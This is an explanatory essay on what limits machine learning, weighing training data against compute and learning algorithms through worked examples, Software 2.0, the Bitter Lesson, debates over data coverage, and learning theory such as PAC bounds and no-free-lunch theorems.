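# Why training data limits machine learning when functions are learned instead of programmed

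## Writing a program and learning one from examples

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples, or from a score, instead of from instructions written by a person. Most of today's artificial intelligence works this way, including the systems that recognise faces, transcribe speech and hold conversations. Engineers collect examples (the training data) and adjust the numbers in a neural network, which is a large formula, until its outputs match the examples. Because the examples replace a programmer's instructions, many people conclude that the supply of examples is what limits AI. Others think that computing power or the learning methods limit it more. Judging between these views requires knowing what a network learns from its examples, and how.

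### Sorting a list and reading a digit

A function assigns an output to every input. Sorting is a function that, given 5, 2, 9, outputs 2, 5, 9. A short program can compute it by taking the numbers from left to right and sliding each one leftward past every larger number. After each step, the numbers handled so far are in order, so the program sorts any list, including lists nobody has tried. The programmer can prove this on paper and needs no sorted lists as examples.

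Reading a handwritten digit is also a function. In the standard version of the task, the input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, given as 784 numbers between 0 (white) and 1 (black). The output is ten scores, one for each digit, and the highest score is the answer. Most people read digits easily, but nobody can spell out how. Nielsen (2015), in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of an online textbook, starts from the rule that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, and finds that every attempt to make it precise runs into exceptions. Some people leave the loop open, and others slant or curl the stroke. A program that receives only 784 brightness values also needs a definition of "loop" before it can look for one.

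LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) came to the same view in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, which describes a handwriting recognition system that read millions of bank cheques. They judge that the variety of natural data makes it "almost impossible to build an accurate recognition system entirely by hand". Engineers had usually programmed by hand the part that picked out strokes and shapes, and used learning only for the final classification. Programming that part was most of the work, and they had to redo it for every new problem.

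Nielsen tested a program that measures how dark an image is and picks the digit whose average darkness is closest, since a 2 usually has more ink than a 1. It got 2,225 of 10,000 images right, compared with about 1,000 for guessing. Cleverer rules of this sort can get more than 50 per cent right with some work. His neural network, whose 74 lines of code contain nothing about loops or strokes, got about 95 per cent, and the record in 2013 was 9,979 out of 10,000.

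Listing the answer for every possible image is also impractical. Even if every pixel were pure black or pure white, there would be 2^784 possible images, a number with 237 digits.

### What "closed form" means

People sometimes misleadingly explain the contrast by saying that digit reading is a function with no closed form. In mathematics, a closed form is a formula that combines constants and variables in finitely many steps, using arithmetic and a list of basic functions chosen by convention, such as the exponential and the logarithm. Borwein and Crandall (2011) call the term "commonplace, yet virtually devoid of rigor", and mathematicians disagree even about whether some well-known constants qualify.

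In the ordinary sense of the term, though, a trained network has a closed form. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and another number called the bias, and passes the sum *z* through a fixed curve. In Nielsen's network the curve is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The network has 784 inputs, 30 neurons in a middle layer and 10 at the output. The middle layer therefore has 784 × 30 + 30 weights and biases and the output layer has 30 × 10 + 10, for a total of 23,860 constants. A person could print the whole formula in a booklet and evaluate it with a pocket calculator. As Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) notes, newer networks mostly replace the sigmoid with thresholding at zero. That also has a formula, (z + √(z²))/2.

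Nobody knows how to work out the 23,860 constants by thinking about digits, so we lack an explicit program, meaning instructions that a person knows how to write down. A learned function is a mapping that a computer finds by adjusting the constants, called parameters, to fit examples or a score. Approximation theorems address whether suitable constants exist, and training is the search for them.

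### Fitting two parameters to two examples

The search works the same way with two parameters as with billions. Suppose a taxi firm charges 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilometre, and a learner knows nothing of this tariff except two receipts: 1 km cost 5 euros, and 2 km cost 7. These are the input-output pairs. The learner's formula is

fare = *w* × distance + *b*

with both parameters starting at 0. Its predictions for the two trips are therefore 0 and 0, which are too low by 5 and 7. A single number has to sum up how bad this is. Nielsen's choice, the squared errors added together and divided by twice the number of examples, gives (25 + 49)/4 = 18.5.

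The next step is to compute the gradient, the rate at which that total changes as each parameter changes. For *b* it is the average of (prediction − true fare), or −6. For *w* it is the average of each difference times its distance, (−5 × 1 − 7 × 2)/2 = −9.5. Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the error. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly against its gradient. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, *w* goes from 0 to 0.95 and *b* from 0 to 0.6. The calculation then repeats from the new values.

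| Steps taken | *w* | *b* | Prediction, 1 km (true fare 5) | Prediction, 2 km (true fare 7) | Error | Prediction, 10 km (true fare 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 2.50 | 8.04 | 10.10 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 2.57 | 4.14 | 3.52 | 16.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 | 23.00 |

The last column shows the fitted formula's prediction for a 10 km trip, a distance neither receipt covered. The prediction is correct because the tariff is a straight line and the formula was restricted to straight lines. If the firm added a surcharge after 8 km, the prediction would be wrong, and no one could tell that from the two receipts.

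Training a network requires a gradient for each of its thousands of parameters, and backpropagation computes them all at once. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, illustrates it with L = a × b + a, where a is 2 and b is 3. Changing a affects L by two routes. Through the product, L changes 3 times as fast as a, and through the addition it changes equally fast, so the total rate is 4. Backpropagation starts at the error and works back through every addition and multiplication in the network, multiplying the rates along each route and adding the results.

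Nielsen trained on 50,000 images, taking ten at random for each step and going through the full set thirty times. The 30-neuron network classified 9,129 of the 10,000 test images correctly after one pass and 9,542 at its best, and a version with 100 middle neurons reached 96.59 per cent. Training on the same images gave poor results when the learning rate was too low or too high. At a rate of 0.001 the larger network was still at about 21 per cent after thirty passes, and at 100 the smaller one never did better than guessing.

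The choice of error measure also affects how much a model learns from an example. *Chapter 3 of Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Chiasson's lecture slides on Nielsen's book, describes a single sigmoid neuron with a weight of 2, a bias of 2 and an input of 1. The neuron outputs 0.982 when the right answer is 0, which is close to the largest possible error. With one error measure, the gradient includes the slope of the sigmoid, which is only 0.0177 at that point, so a step with a learning rate of 0.15 moves the weight only from 2 to 1.997. Cross-entropy, another error measure, removes the slope from the gradient, and the same step moves the weight to 1.85.

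### Fitting and memorising

A learner could also have stored the two taxi receipts in a table. It would then have zero error on the training data but no answer for 10 km. The purpose of learning is generalisation, which means correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. LeCun and colleagues write that performance on the training set is of little interest in practice, and that the error rate on a separate test set is what counts. The digit images come from MNIST, whose 60,000 training images show the handwriting of 250 people and whose 10,000 test images show that of 250 others, so a good score requires reading the handwriting of people who did not contribute to the training data.

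Flexible formulas can fit their examples too well. Any sample contains accidental patterns as well as real ones, and fitting alone does not separate the two. Lecturers at the University of Toronto define overfitting as prediction from the accidental patterns. In a worked example from the U.S. Naval Academy, a second-order curve has an error of 0.029 on the training points and 0.120 on the test points. A tenth-order curve, which has more parameters, has an error of exactly 0 on the training points and 7,680 on the test points. In a later chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen deliberately causes overfitting by training the network with 23,860 parameters on only 1,000 images.

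More examples narrow the difference. LeCun and colleagues give an approximate rule for the gap between test error and training error:

gap ≈ k (h/P)^α

P is the number of training examples, h measures how complicated a function the learner can fit, k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Four times as many examples therefore cut the gap to between a half and a quarter of its size. The rule covers only the gap, so a learner that is too simple for its task can have a tiny gap and still be wrong on nearly every input. Making the learner more flexible lowers its training error but widens the gap.

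A sorting program can be proved correct, whereas a learned function is judged by its score on a test set. That score applies only to inputs that resemble the test set, and it is reliable only if the test set was not used to develop the function. Engineers who try many settings and keep whichever scores best on the test set have in effect fitted the settings to it. To avoid this, they usually hold back another portion of the data, the validation set, for choosing settings. Textbooks such as *Deep Learning with Python* teach this three-way split as standard practice.

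### Text as a supply of examples

Learning from input-output pairs is called supervised learning. For digits, someone had to supply the right answer for each of 70,000 images. Text already contains the answers, because a language model is trained to predict the next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. In Karpathy's program, a complete language model in 200 lines of code, the tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the beginning and end of each document. The documents are 32,033 names, and the name "emma" yields five input-output pairs.

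| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| marker | e |
| marker, e | m |
| marker, e, m | m |
| marker, e, m, m | a |
| marker, e, m, m, a | marker |

An image of a 7 has one right label, but many letters can follow "em", so the model outputs a probability for each of the 27 tokens. The error on a pair is again the cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Assigning all 27 tokens equal probability gives an error of about 3.3. Karpathy's model has 4,192 parameters, and after 1,000 training steps on one name each, its error was about 2.37. This corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of roughly 9 per cent, compared with under 4 per cent for guessing evenly. The trained model then generated new names, including "kamon", "karia" and "vialan".

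Any web page, book or piece of computer code can be split into pairs in the same way without labelling, and a thousand tokens make about a thousand pairs, so the internet could become a training set. Companies now train on trillions of tokens from it, though people still decide what goes in: Karpathy lists removing duplicates, filtering for quality and balancing the mix of subjects. Good prediction also takes more than spelling, since a model needs a fact about France to continue "The capital of France is".

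Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the stage in which a model picks up grammar, meaning and broad knowledge of the world, and which uses most of the computation. A model fresh from pretraining only continues documents, so a much smaller stage, fine-tuning, then trains it on curated examples such as instructions paired with good responses.

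Compute is the arithmetic that training uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Scoring one image with Nielsen's smaller network takes about 48,000 FLOP, and the full training run takes roughly 200 billion, assuming the backward sweep takes twice as many operations as the scoring. A computer in 2015 could do this in a few minutes, whereas training a leading language model uses thousands of specialised processors for months.

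Reinforcement learning does not require correct answers. The model makes an attempt, then a person, another model or an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The model learns from its own output, and people supply tasks and a way to score the attempts instead of worked examples.

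## The argument that learned programs depend on their data

In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, who then ran Tesla's AI work, published *Software 2.0*, a widely read argument for putting data at the centre of software development. He calls programs that people write line by line Software 1.0, and the weights of a trained network Software 2.0.

### Karpathy's six steps

1. For many real-world problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour, or at least recognising it, is much easier than writing the program.
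2. The engineer therefore sets a goal, usually a set of examples to match, and chooses an architecture, meaning the layout of the network's layers and connections. The architecture determines which programs the search can reach.
3. The dataset and the architecture together act as source code, the text that programmers write. Training acts as the compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a machine can run. The trained weights are the finished program.
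4. Architectures and training software are becoming standard goods that any team can pick up.
5. Most of the remaining work is therefore on the dataset. One group of people labels, cleans and extends it, while a few programmers maintain the training software.
6. When the network fails on a rare case, the team adds labelled examples of that case and trains again, instead of writing code for it.

Many Europeans write a 7 with a bar through the stem. If a digit reader kept misreading barred sevens, a Software 1.0 team would write a rule about bars and then deal with its exceptions, while a Software 2.0 team would add a few hundred barred sevens to the training set. *Deep Learning is Eating Software* (Warden, 2017) describes projects across Google taking the second approach, with the developer becoming "a teacher, a curator of training data and an analyst of results".

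Much of the argument depends on step 4. If network design were still the hard part, the work would not shift to data even if steps 1 to 3 were true. Karpathy offers step 4 as an observation about most practical applications in 2017, and he mentions that researchers had begun to search automatically for better architectures, so network design was still an open question. Step 5 is about where engineers spend their time, but a team can spend most of its week cleaning labels and still gain more from a bigger computer. Karpathy himself treats data and compute alike when he says that a team with more of either can enlarge the network, retrain it and have a better program.

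The essay also covers goals that need no example pairs, such as "win a game of Go". Nobody has to label board positions with the right move, because the rules determine who won. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, was the strongest Go player in the world by the time of the essay. It generated its own training data, so more compute meant more games, and steps 5 and 6 hardly apply to it. Karpathy's general condition is that someone can evaluate attempts repeatedly and with little effort. In 2025 he developed this condition into a thesis about which tasks AI will automate first.

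### Translation, captions and a trillion words

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, had made a related argument about language eight years earlier in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that machine learning had done so well at translation and speech recognition, which are harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic, because people translate and transcribe every day. The European Union and news agencies need translations and broadcasters caption speech, so a large set of input-output pairs already exists. Hardly anyone labels parts of speech in their daily work, so a training set for that task needs skilled annotators, who are slow and often disagree.

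They also argue that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. One of their examples is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm produced poor results with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite good results with millions.

Halevy and colleagues' advice on models has aged less well. The language models they had in mind were mostly tables of how often each short sequence of words occurs, and Google had released such counts for a trillion words of web text in 2006. OpenAI's GPT-3, a neural network from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens and could write several coherent paragraphs, which no table of five-word sequences can do. A different kind of model, with far more computing power, learned much more from less text. Halevy and colleagues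 partly allow for this when they write that the trillion words could support a complete model of certain tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

### Specifying the behaviour and being in short supply

Calling data the binding input to AI can mean two things. The specification claim is that the wanted behaviour is specified through data, as it is through a programmer's instructions in ordinary software. The scarcity claim is that data is in short supply, so more of it would raise performance while more compute or a better learning method would add little. Karpathy's steps support the specification claim, but scarcity does not follow from it. An architect's drawings specify a house, for example, but a building project that is running late is usually short of bricks or bricklayers rather than drawings.

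The learner can limit the result even when data is plentiful. Suppose the taxi firm that charges 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilometre adds 5 euros to every trip over 8 km. Trips of 1, 2 and 10 km then cost 5, 7 and 28 euros, and no straight line passes through all three points. A learner that can only fit *w* × distance + *b* will get some fares wrong even after a million more receipts, although a person could work out the tariff from them. It needs a formula with an extra term that applies only to trips over 8 km.

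Compute can be the limit too. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. It is like a panel of 50 switches and a lamp, where three of the switches control the lamp and it lights when an odd number of those three are on. Each example gives a random setting of all 50 switches and whether the lamp was lit. There are 19,600 ways to pick three switches out of 50, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong choice remains is about 2 per cent, so 20 examples are almost certain to specify the function.

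Finding the switches that matter takes much longer. A learner that has found two of the three predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, just like a learner that has found none, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it is getting closer. For methods that learn from noisy averages over examples, such as gradient descent, theorists have shown that the work must grow about as fast as n^k, where n is the number of switches and k is the number that matter. With 50 switches, n^k is 125,000 if three matter and about 15.6 billion if six do, although 30 examples would still almost certainly be enough to identify the six.

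Barak and colleagues ran experiments with up to 30 inputs, of which two to four mattered. Many kinds of network solved the puzzle, and the number of steps they took grew roughly as the theory predicts. With most designs, the error barely moved for a long stretch of training and then fell suddenly. In the main experiments the networks trained on fresh examples at every step, so they also used far more data than the answer required. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. If the lamp never misfires, the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations finds the switches quickly from a little over 50 examples. If it misfires now and then, that method fails. Researchers believe that every method then needs work that grows as a power of n, with the power rising with k, and that more examples would not remove this requirement.

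In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled images. On the 2010 contest images, the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses 17.0 per cent of the time, considerably better than earlier methods. They write that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory of their graphics processors and how long they were willing to wait for training, which took five to six days on two processors with 3 gigabytes each. A version with half as many feature detectors per convolutional layer fitted on one processor, but its error rate was 1.2 points higher.

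The network in "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) had 60 million parameters but too little training data. Each label picked one of 1,000 classes, which supplies about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits in total. The network overfitted until its designers added shifted and mirrored copies of the images and switched off a random half of the neurons in two of its layers during training. They expected both faster processors and bigger datasets to improve the results.

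They also think that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task of recognising objects, so the model needed prior knowledge as well. In their network this came from convolution, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a feature looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Researchers call such a built-in preference for some functions over others an inductive bias.

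The scarce input can also change from one model to the next. In a 2025 talk about training GPT-4.5, quoted in Lockwood's notes *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI staff said the company was largely short of compute up to and including GPT-4, but "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data from GPT-4.5 onwards. In both periods, the text specified what the models learned.

### The case that coverage is now the constraint

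*A Stargate for Data* (DePue, 2026) makes the strongest current argument that data is scarce. Will DePue, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, argues that today's AI can't yet automate the economy because it lacks "data coverage: every app, workflow, edge case, process" that sits in private stores or in someone's head. He thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning are already sufficient for most paid work, given the data, modest algorithmic progress and more compute. People once expected that a computer would need general intelligence to play chess well, but chess engines do so without it. DePue expects that software, mathematics and most of the economy won't require it either.

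DePue describes compute as a commodity that has grown fairly smoothly, since every lab buys the same chips. The internet gave AI companies a one-time windfall of data. People had spent decades putting books, discussions and code online for their own reasons, and the companies could then use it all. But much of what people do at work is not online, because nobody wrote down the procedures or know-how. He therefore expects AI to spread through the economy as fast as people collect data about that work. He adds that data becomes more valuable as models improve. A dataset that raises performance by one percentage point is worth a great deal if it takes a system from doing 99 per cent of a job to doing all of it.

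His main evidence is that models do worst in fields with little material on the web. He is sure that the leading models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if their training data covered those fields equally well. That may be right, but nobody has run the comparison. Software also differs from law in that a computer can run a program and check the result, so coverage may explain only part of the gap.

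DePue builds on James Betker's short post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). Betker, who had trained many image and text generators at OpenAI, reports that models of very different design end up behaving the same way if they train on the same dataset for long enough. For example, convolutional image networks produce the same images as image networks that use the design of language models. He concludes that a model's behaviour depends on its dataset, "nothing else", and that architecture and training settings are only ways of delivering compute efficiently. Names such as ChatGPT and Claude therefore refer to datasets, he says.

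The post contains no measurements, though Betker had unusually good access to the evidence. His claim also assumes that the models have enough weights and training time, so it doesn't cover cases where compute is short. Betker therefore argues for the specification claim but leaves open whether a lab with a limited budget would gain more from data or from processors. DePue needs his separate points about commodity chips and the exhausted internet to argue that data is scarce.

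Some researchers also dispute Betker's "nothing else". An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of parameters, and most people choose one for its speed. According to *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), the choice also affects which solution the network reaches. A network's error can have many low points, and two optimisers starting from the same place may settle in different ones. The optimiser then carries an inductive bias, just as an architecture does. Both views could be true for different inputs. Where examples are dense, they leave the optimiser little room to affect the solution, and Betker's models would behave alike there. I expect the optimiser to matter most for inputs far from any example.

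Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, agrees in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that data has driven recent progress. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, and he sees little sign that this gap has narrowed. He also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by training on a public model's answers, but they cannot see its training tricks, so he infers that the data matters more. However, researchers who change employers can also spread the tricks, which weakens this inference.

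Jack Morris reads the history of AI in the same way in a 2025 essay, which MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data* quotes at length. In his account, the 2012 image network made it possible to learn from ImageNet, and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, made it possible to learn from the text of the internet. Later methods added human ratings of answers, and then tools such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. Except for the ratings, though, all of these existed before the methods that used them, so the same history also fits the view that the missing input each time was a better way to learn.

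### Sutton on computing power

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, draws a different lesson from seventy years of AI research. He argues that general methods that use growing computing power win in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes theirs. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical methods by using even more computation and huge training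 sets.

Sutton and Karpathy agree that learning works better than hand-written knowledge, but they emphasize different inputs. Sutton attributes progress to the falling price of computation, and he considers search and learning the two methods that can use any amount of it. Self-play is his best case against a data limit, because computation produces the training examples.

Sutton's history does not settle the matter, for two reasons. Chess and Go have rules that let a computer generate and score unlimited games, but most jobs have no such rules. And in speech and vision, computation and training data grew together. In a later prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say neural networks disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. Sutton does not discuss what happens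 if computation keeps growing and the supply of human data stops.

### A better learner

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, addresses that case. It begins by separating three kinds of shortage, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the taxi firm with its surcharge after 8 km.

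| What is short | Meaning | Forethought's example | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind the learner already has | More text like Wikipedia | More receipts for trips under 8 km |
| Quality | Data that shows the same skills better | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems | Exact distances instead of rounded ones |
| Coverage | Data on knowledge or skills that are missing altogether | How to operate machines in a factory | Receipts for trips over 8 km |

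A task can move from one row to another depending on what the data records. Forethought's example is a financial model in a spreadsheet. A thousand finished spreadsheets show the result but not the steps for building it, so recordings of people at work would add coverage. Among the earlier arguments, Halevy and colleagues were mostly writing about quantity, and were willing to give up quality to get it, while DePue's claim is about coverage.

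Forethought replies to the scarcity claim by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games. The Transformer was designed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, yet it also lets people understand string theory. Forethought estimates that today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime, so a learner that needs far less data must be possible.

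Forethought argues that if AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed it up by themselves, they could search inside a data centre for a learner that needs only about as much data on each job as a human trainee does. They would develop it on some digital tasks, test it on others, and keep whatever transferred. For a common job, 1,000 people could then wear cameras and record their screens for four months, which would give the learner more than 300 years of experience.

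Among the examples of transfer, AlphaZero and image Transformers show only that a learning algorithm can work in a new field when given plenty of data there. AlphaZero played millions of games to learn each board game, and the Transformers trained on huge sets of images. Human learning is the only example that carries over to new fields and needs little data, and nobody knows how to reproduce it. Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models, meaning how few examples they need, has improved so far. It places some of its hope in learning from the prompt, where a model picks up a task from the prompt's contents without changing its weights. This already takes far fewer examples than training from scratch, though it is less flexible than human learning and does not work over such long periods.

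Forethought also expects data to slow progress at several points, for instance when models pass the level of the best human examples, and thinks shortages of quantity and quality already slow pretraining. Its disagreement with DePue is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. In reply to the better-learner argument, DePue says that algorithmic progress is slow and unpredictable while the present recipe works, and that no learner can make up for information nobody has recorded. He is right about the second point, since no learner could discover the taxi surcharge from receipts for short trips, which don't record it. But a good learner might need only a few receipts for long trips where a network needs thousands, and Forethought's argument depends on that reduction.

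They still disagree over how long the missing data would take to collect. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, a lab would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to add up to several years. Forethought thinks the larger risk is that companies will refuse to share their data, because it sets them apart from competitors. It expects most of that reluctance to be overcome by exclusive deals, in which the trained model works only for the company that supplied the data. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the research speed-up.

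## What theory proves about learning from examples

Forethought and DePue disagree about how far a better learner can make up for missing examples. Mathematicians have studied this tradeoff since the 1980s, and for some simple tasks they can calculate exactly how many fewer examples a learner needs when it makes a given assumption. They study separately whether a network can compute the wanted function at all and how much computation it takes to find that function.

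### A network for every continuous function

The straight-line formula for taxi fares cannot represent the 5-euro surcharge on trips over 8 km, but one extra neuron can add it. The term 5 × σ(100 × (distance − 8)), where σ is the sigmoid, adds almost nothing at 7.9 km and almost exactly 5 euros at 8.1 km. Another neuron with a negative multiplier could remove the surcharge at 20 km, and enough of these steps up and down can approximate any curve as closely as we like.

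Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for any number of inputs. Take a continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and choose a tolerance ε, however small. Then there is a sum

G(x) = Σ αⱼ σ(yⱼ · x + θⱼ), with j running from 1 to N,

such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x. Each term is a neuron with weights yⱼ and bias θⱼ, so G is a network with one middle layer of N neurons. A jump like the surcharge is not continuous, but Cybenko showed that a network can also match functions that sort inputs into categories, except on a share of inputs that can be as small as one likes. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for practically every function that anyone would write down, "provided sufficiently many hidden units are available".

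Neither theorem limits N, the number of terms in the sum, and Cybenko suspected that the great majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". His proof assumes that there is a continuous function these sums cannot approximate, then derives a contradiction, so it doesn't construct a network or find any weights. It also doesn't use examples, because f is known in full from the start. The ability to approximate any continuous function is common. Sums of sines and cosines have it, as Cybenko points out, and a lookup table can store any function with a finite list of inputs.

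The ability to express any function is a problem for a learner. Among the networks that match every receipt for trips under 8 km, some predict a fare of 23 euros for a 10 km trip, some 28 euros and some nothing, and the receipts provide no basis for choosing between them.

### Twenty switches and a lamp

If 20 switches determine whether a lamp is lit, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible settings of the switches. A function assigns lit or dark to each setting, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

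Suppose a learner has seen the lamp under half of the settings and assumes nothing about the wiring. The lamp could behave in 2^524,288 ways on the unseen half, all consistent with the examples. For any unseen setting, the lamp is lit in exactly half of these. Averaged over all of them, any method of guessing has an error of 50 per cent on the unseen settings and 25 per cent overall. After seeing nine tenths of the settings, the learner would still be guessing on the last tenth.

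Suppose the learner knows the function is a parity, meaning the lamp lights when an odd number of the connected switches are on. Each switch is either connected or not, so only 2^20 candidates remain, and simultaneous equations can pick out the right one. With three switches, let v₁, v₂ and v₃ record whether each is connected (1) or not (0). The lamp lights when only switches 1 and 2 are on, so v₁ + v₂ is odd. It lights when only 2 and 3 are on, so v₂ + v₃ is odd. It stays dark when only 2 is on, so v₂ is 0, and v₁ and v₃ must both be 1.

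With 20 switches, 20 examples are enough to identify the parity if they are linearly independent, meaning that no example's equation follows from the others. Collecting 20 such examples takes just under 22 random settings on average. A learner that didn't know the function was a parity would need all 1,048,576 settings to be sure which function it was.

Twenty examples are enough only if the learner is right to assume that the lamp follows a parity rule. If the lamp instead lights whenever more than ten switches are on, the 20 equations still have a solution, because any 20 readings from independent settings fit exactly one parity. That parity would predict the lamp's state at new settings little better than a coin toss. A few more readings would expose the mistake, since each has about an even chance of contradicting the fitted parity, but the learner would still not know what to assume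 instead.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) generalizes this kind of counting into one of the "no free lunch" theorems. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on unseen cases for equally many possible target functions. For example, cross-validation, which chooses the method that scores best on held-back data, performs the same as choosing the method that scores worst when averaged over all possible functions.

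Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the theorems do not make all learning methods equally justified, because they average over all functions as if each were equally likely. The output for each setting of the switches is then an independent coin toss, so the settings already seen carry no information about the rest. Using that average therefore assumes from the start that learning is impossible. The paper does accept the narrower claim, made by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980, that a learner cannot go beyond its examples without an inductive bias.

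Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate functions chosen by a person. Theory can show that a method makes good use of any set it is given, but not that the person chose a good set.

### The price of a larger set of candidates

Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" learning made it possible to calculate how many examples a learner needs for a given set of candidate functions. The simplest version, in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), assumes that the true function is in a set H of |H| candidates. The learner sees m random examples and picks any candidate that matches them all.

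A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases matches one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad candidates, so the chance that even one of them survives is below |H| × e^(−εm). To keep that chance under δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For the parities of 20 switches, ln |H| is 20 × ln 2, or 13.86. For an error of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/δ) is 3.00 and m is about 1,690. The same formula gives m for other assumptions about the lamp.

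| What the learner assumes | Functions left | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 72.7 million |
| At most five of the switches matter | at most 6.7 × 10^13 | 3,483 |
| The function is a parity | 1,048,576 | 1,686 |
| The function is a parity of exactly three switches | 1,140 | 1,004 |

The number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, so it can consider trillions of functions if it can rule out most of the others.

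These figures are upper limits, often far above what the task needs. Elimination finds the parity from about 22 examples, but the formula gives 1,686 because it allows for wrong candidates that err on only slightly more than 1 per cent of cases. A wrong parity errs on exactly half of all settings, so with one half in place of 0.99 in the argument above, 25 examples are enough. However, the formula also holds when nearly all the examples show the same setting, and the calculation with one half does not.

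If no candidate is perfect, or the labels contain mistakes, learning takes more examples. The usual bound on the gap between training error and true error then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, and for the parity class a gap of 1 percentage point takes about 84,300 examples instead of 1,690. This explains the range in the rule from LeCun and colleagues, in which the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/m^α, with α between 0.5 and 1. The exponent is 1 when a perfect candidate exists and 0.5 in the general case.

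### The curse of dimensionality

Most practical inputs are quantities such as distance or brightness, so proofs can't rely on counting functions and instead need an assumption such as smoothness, which means that nearby inputs have similar outputs. A learner can then divide the range of inputs into cells and predict the average output of the examples in each cell. If each input is divided into ten intervals, one input requires 10 cells, two require 100, and the 784 pixels of a digit image require 10^784, so almost every cell contains no examples.

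The best cell width balances two errors. Say that each cell has width h, that there are D inputs and n examples, and that the examples contain some noise. Ignoring the variation inside a cell costs a squared error of about h², and averaging the roughly n × h^D noisy examples in it leaves about 1/(n × h^D). These are equal when h = n^(−1/(2+D)), which makes the squared error about n^(−2/(2+D)). If the function is smoother, with s bounded derivatives instead of one, the rate becomes

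n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

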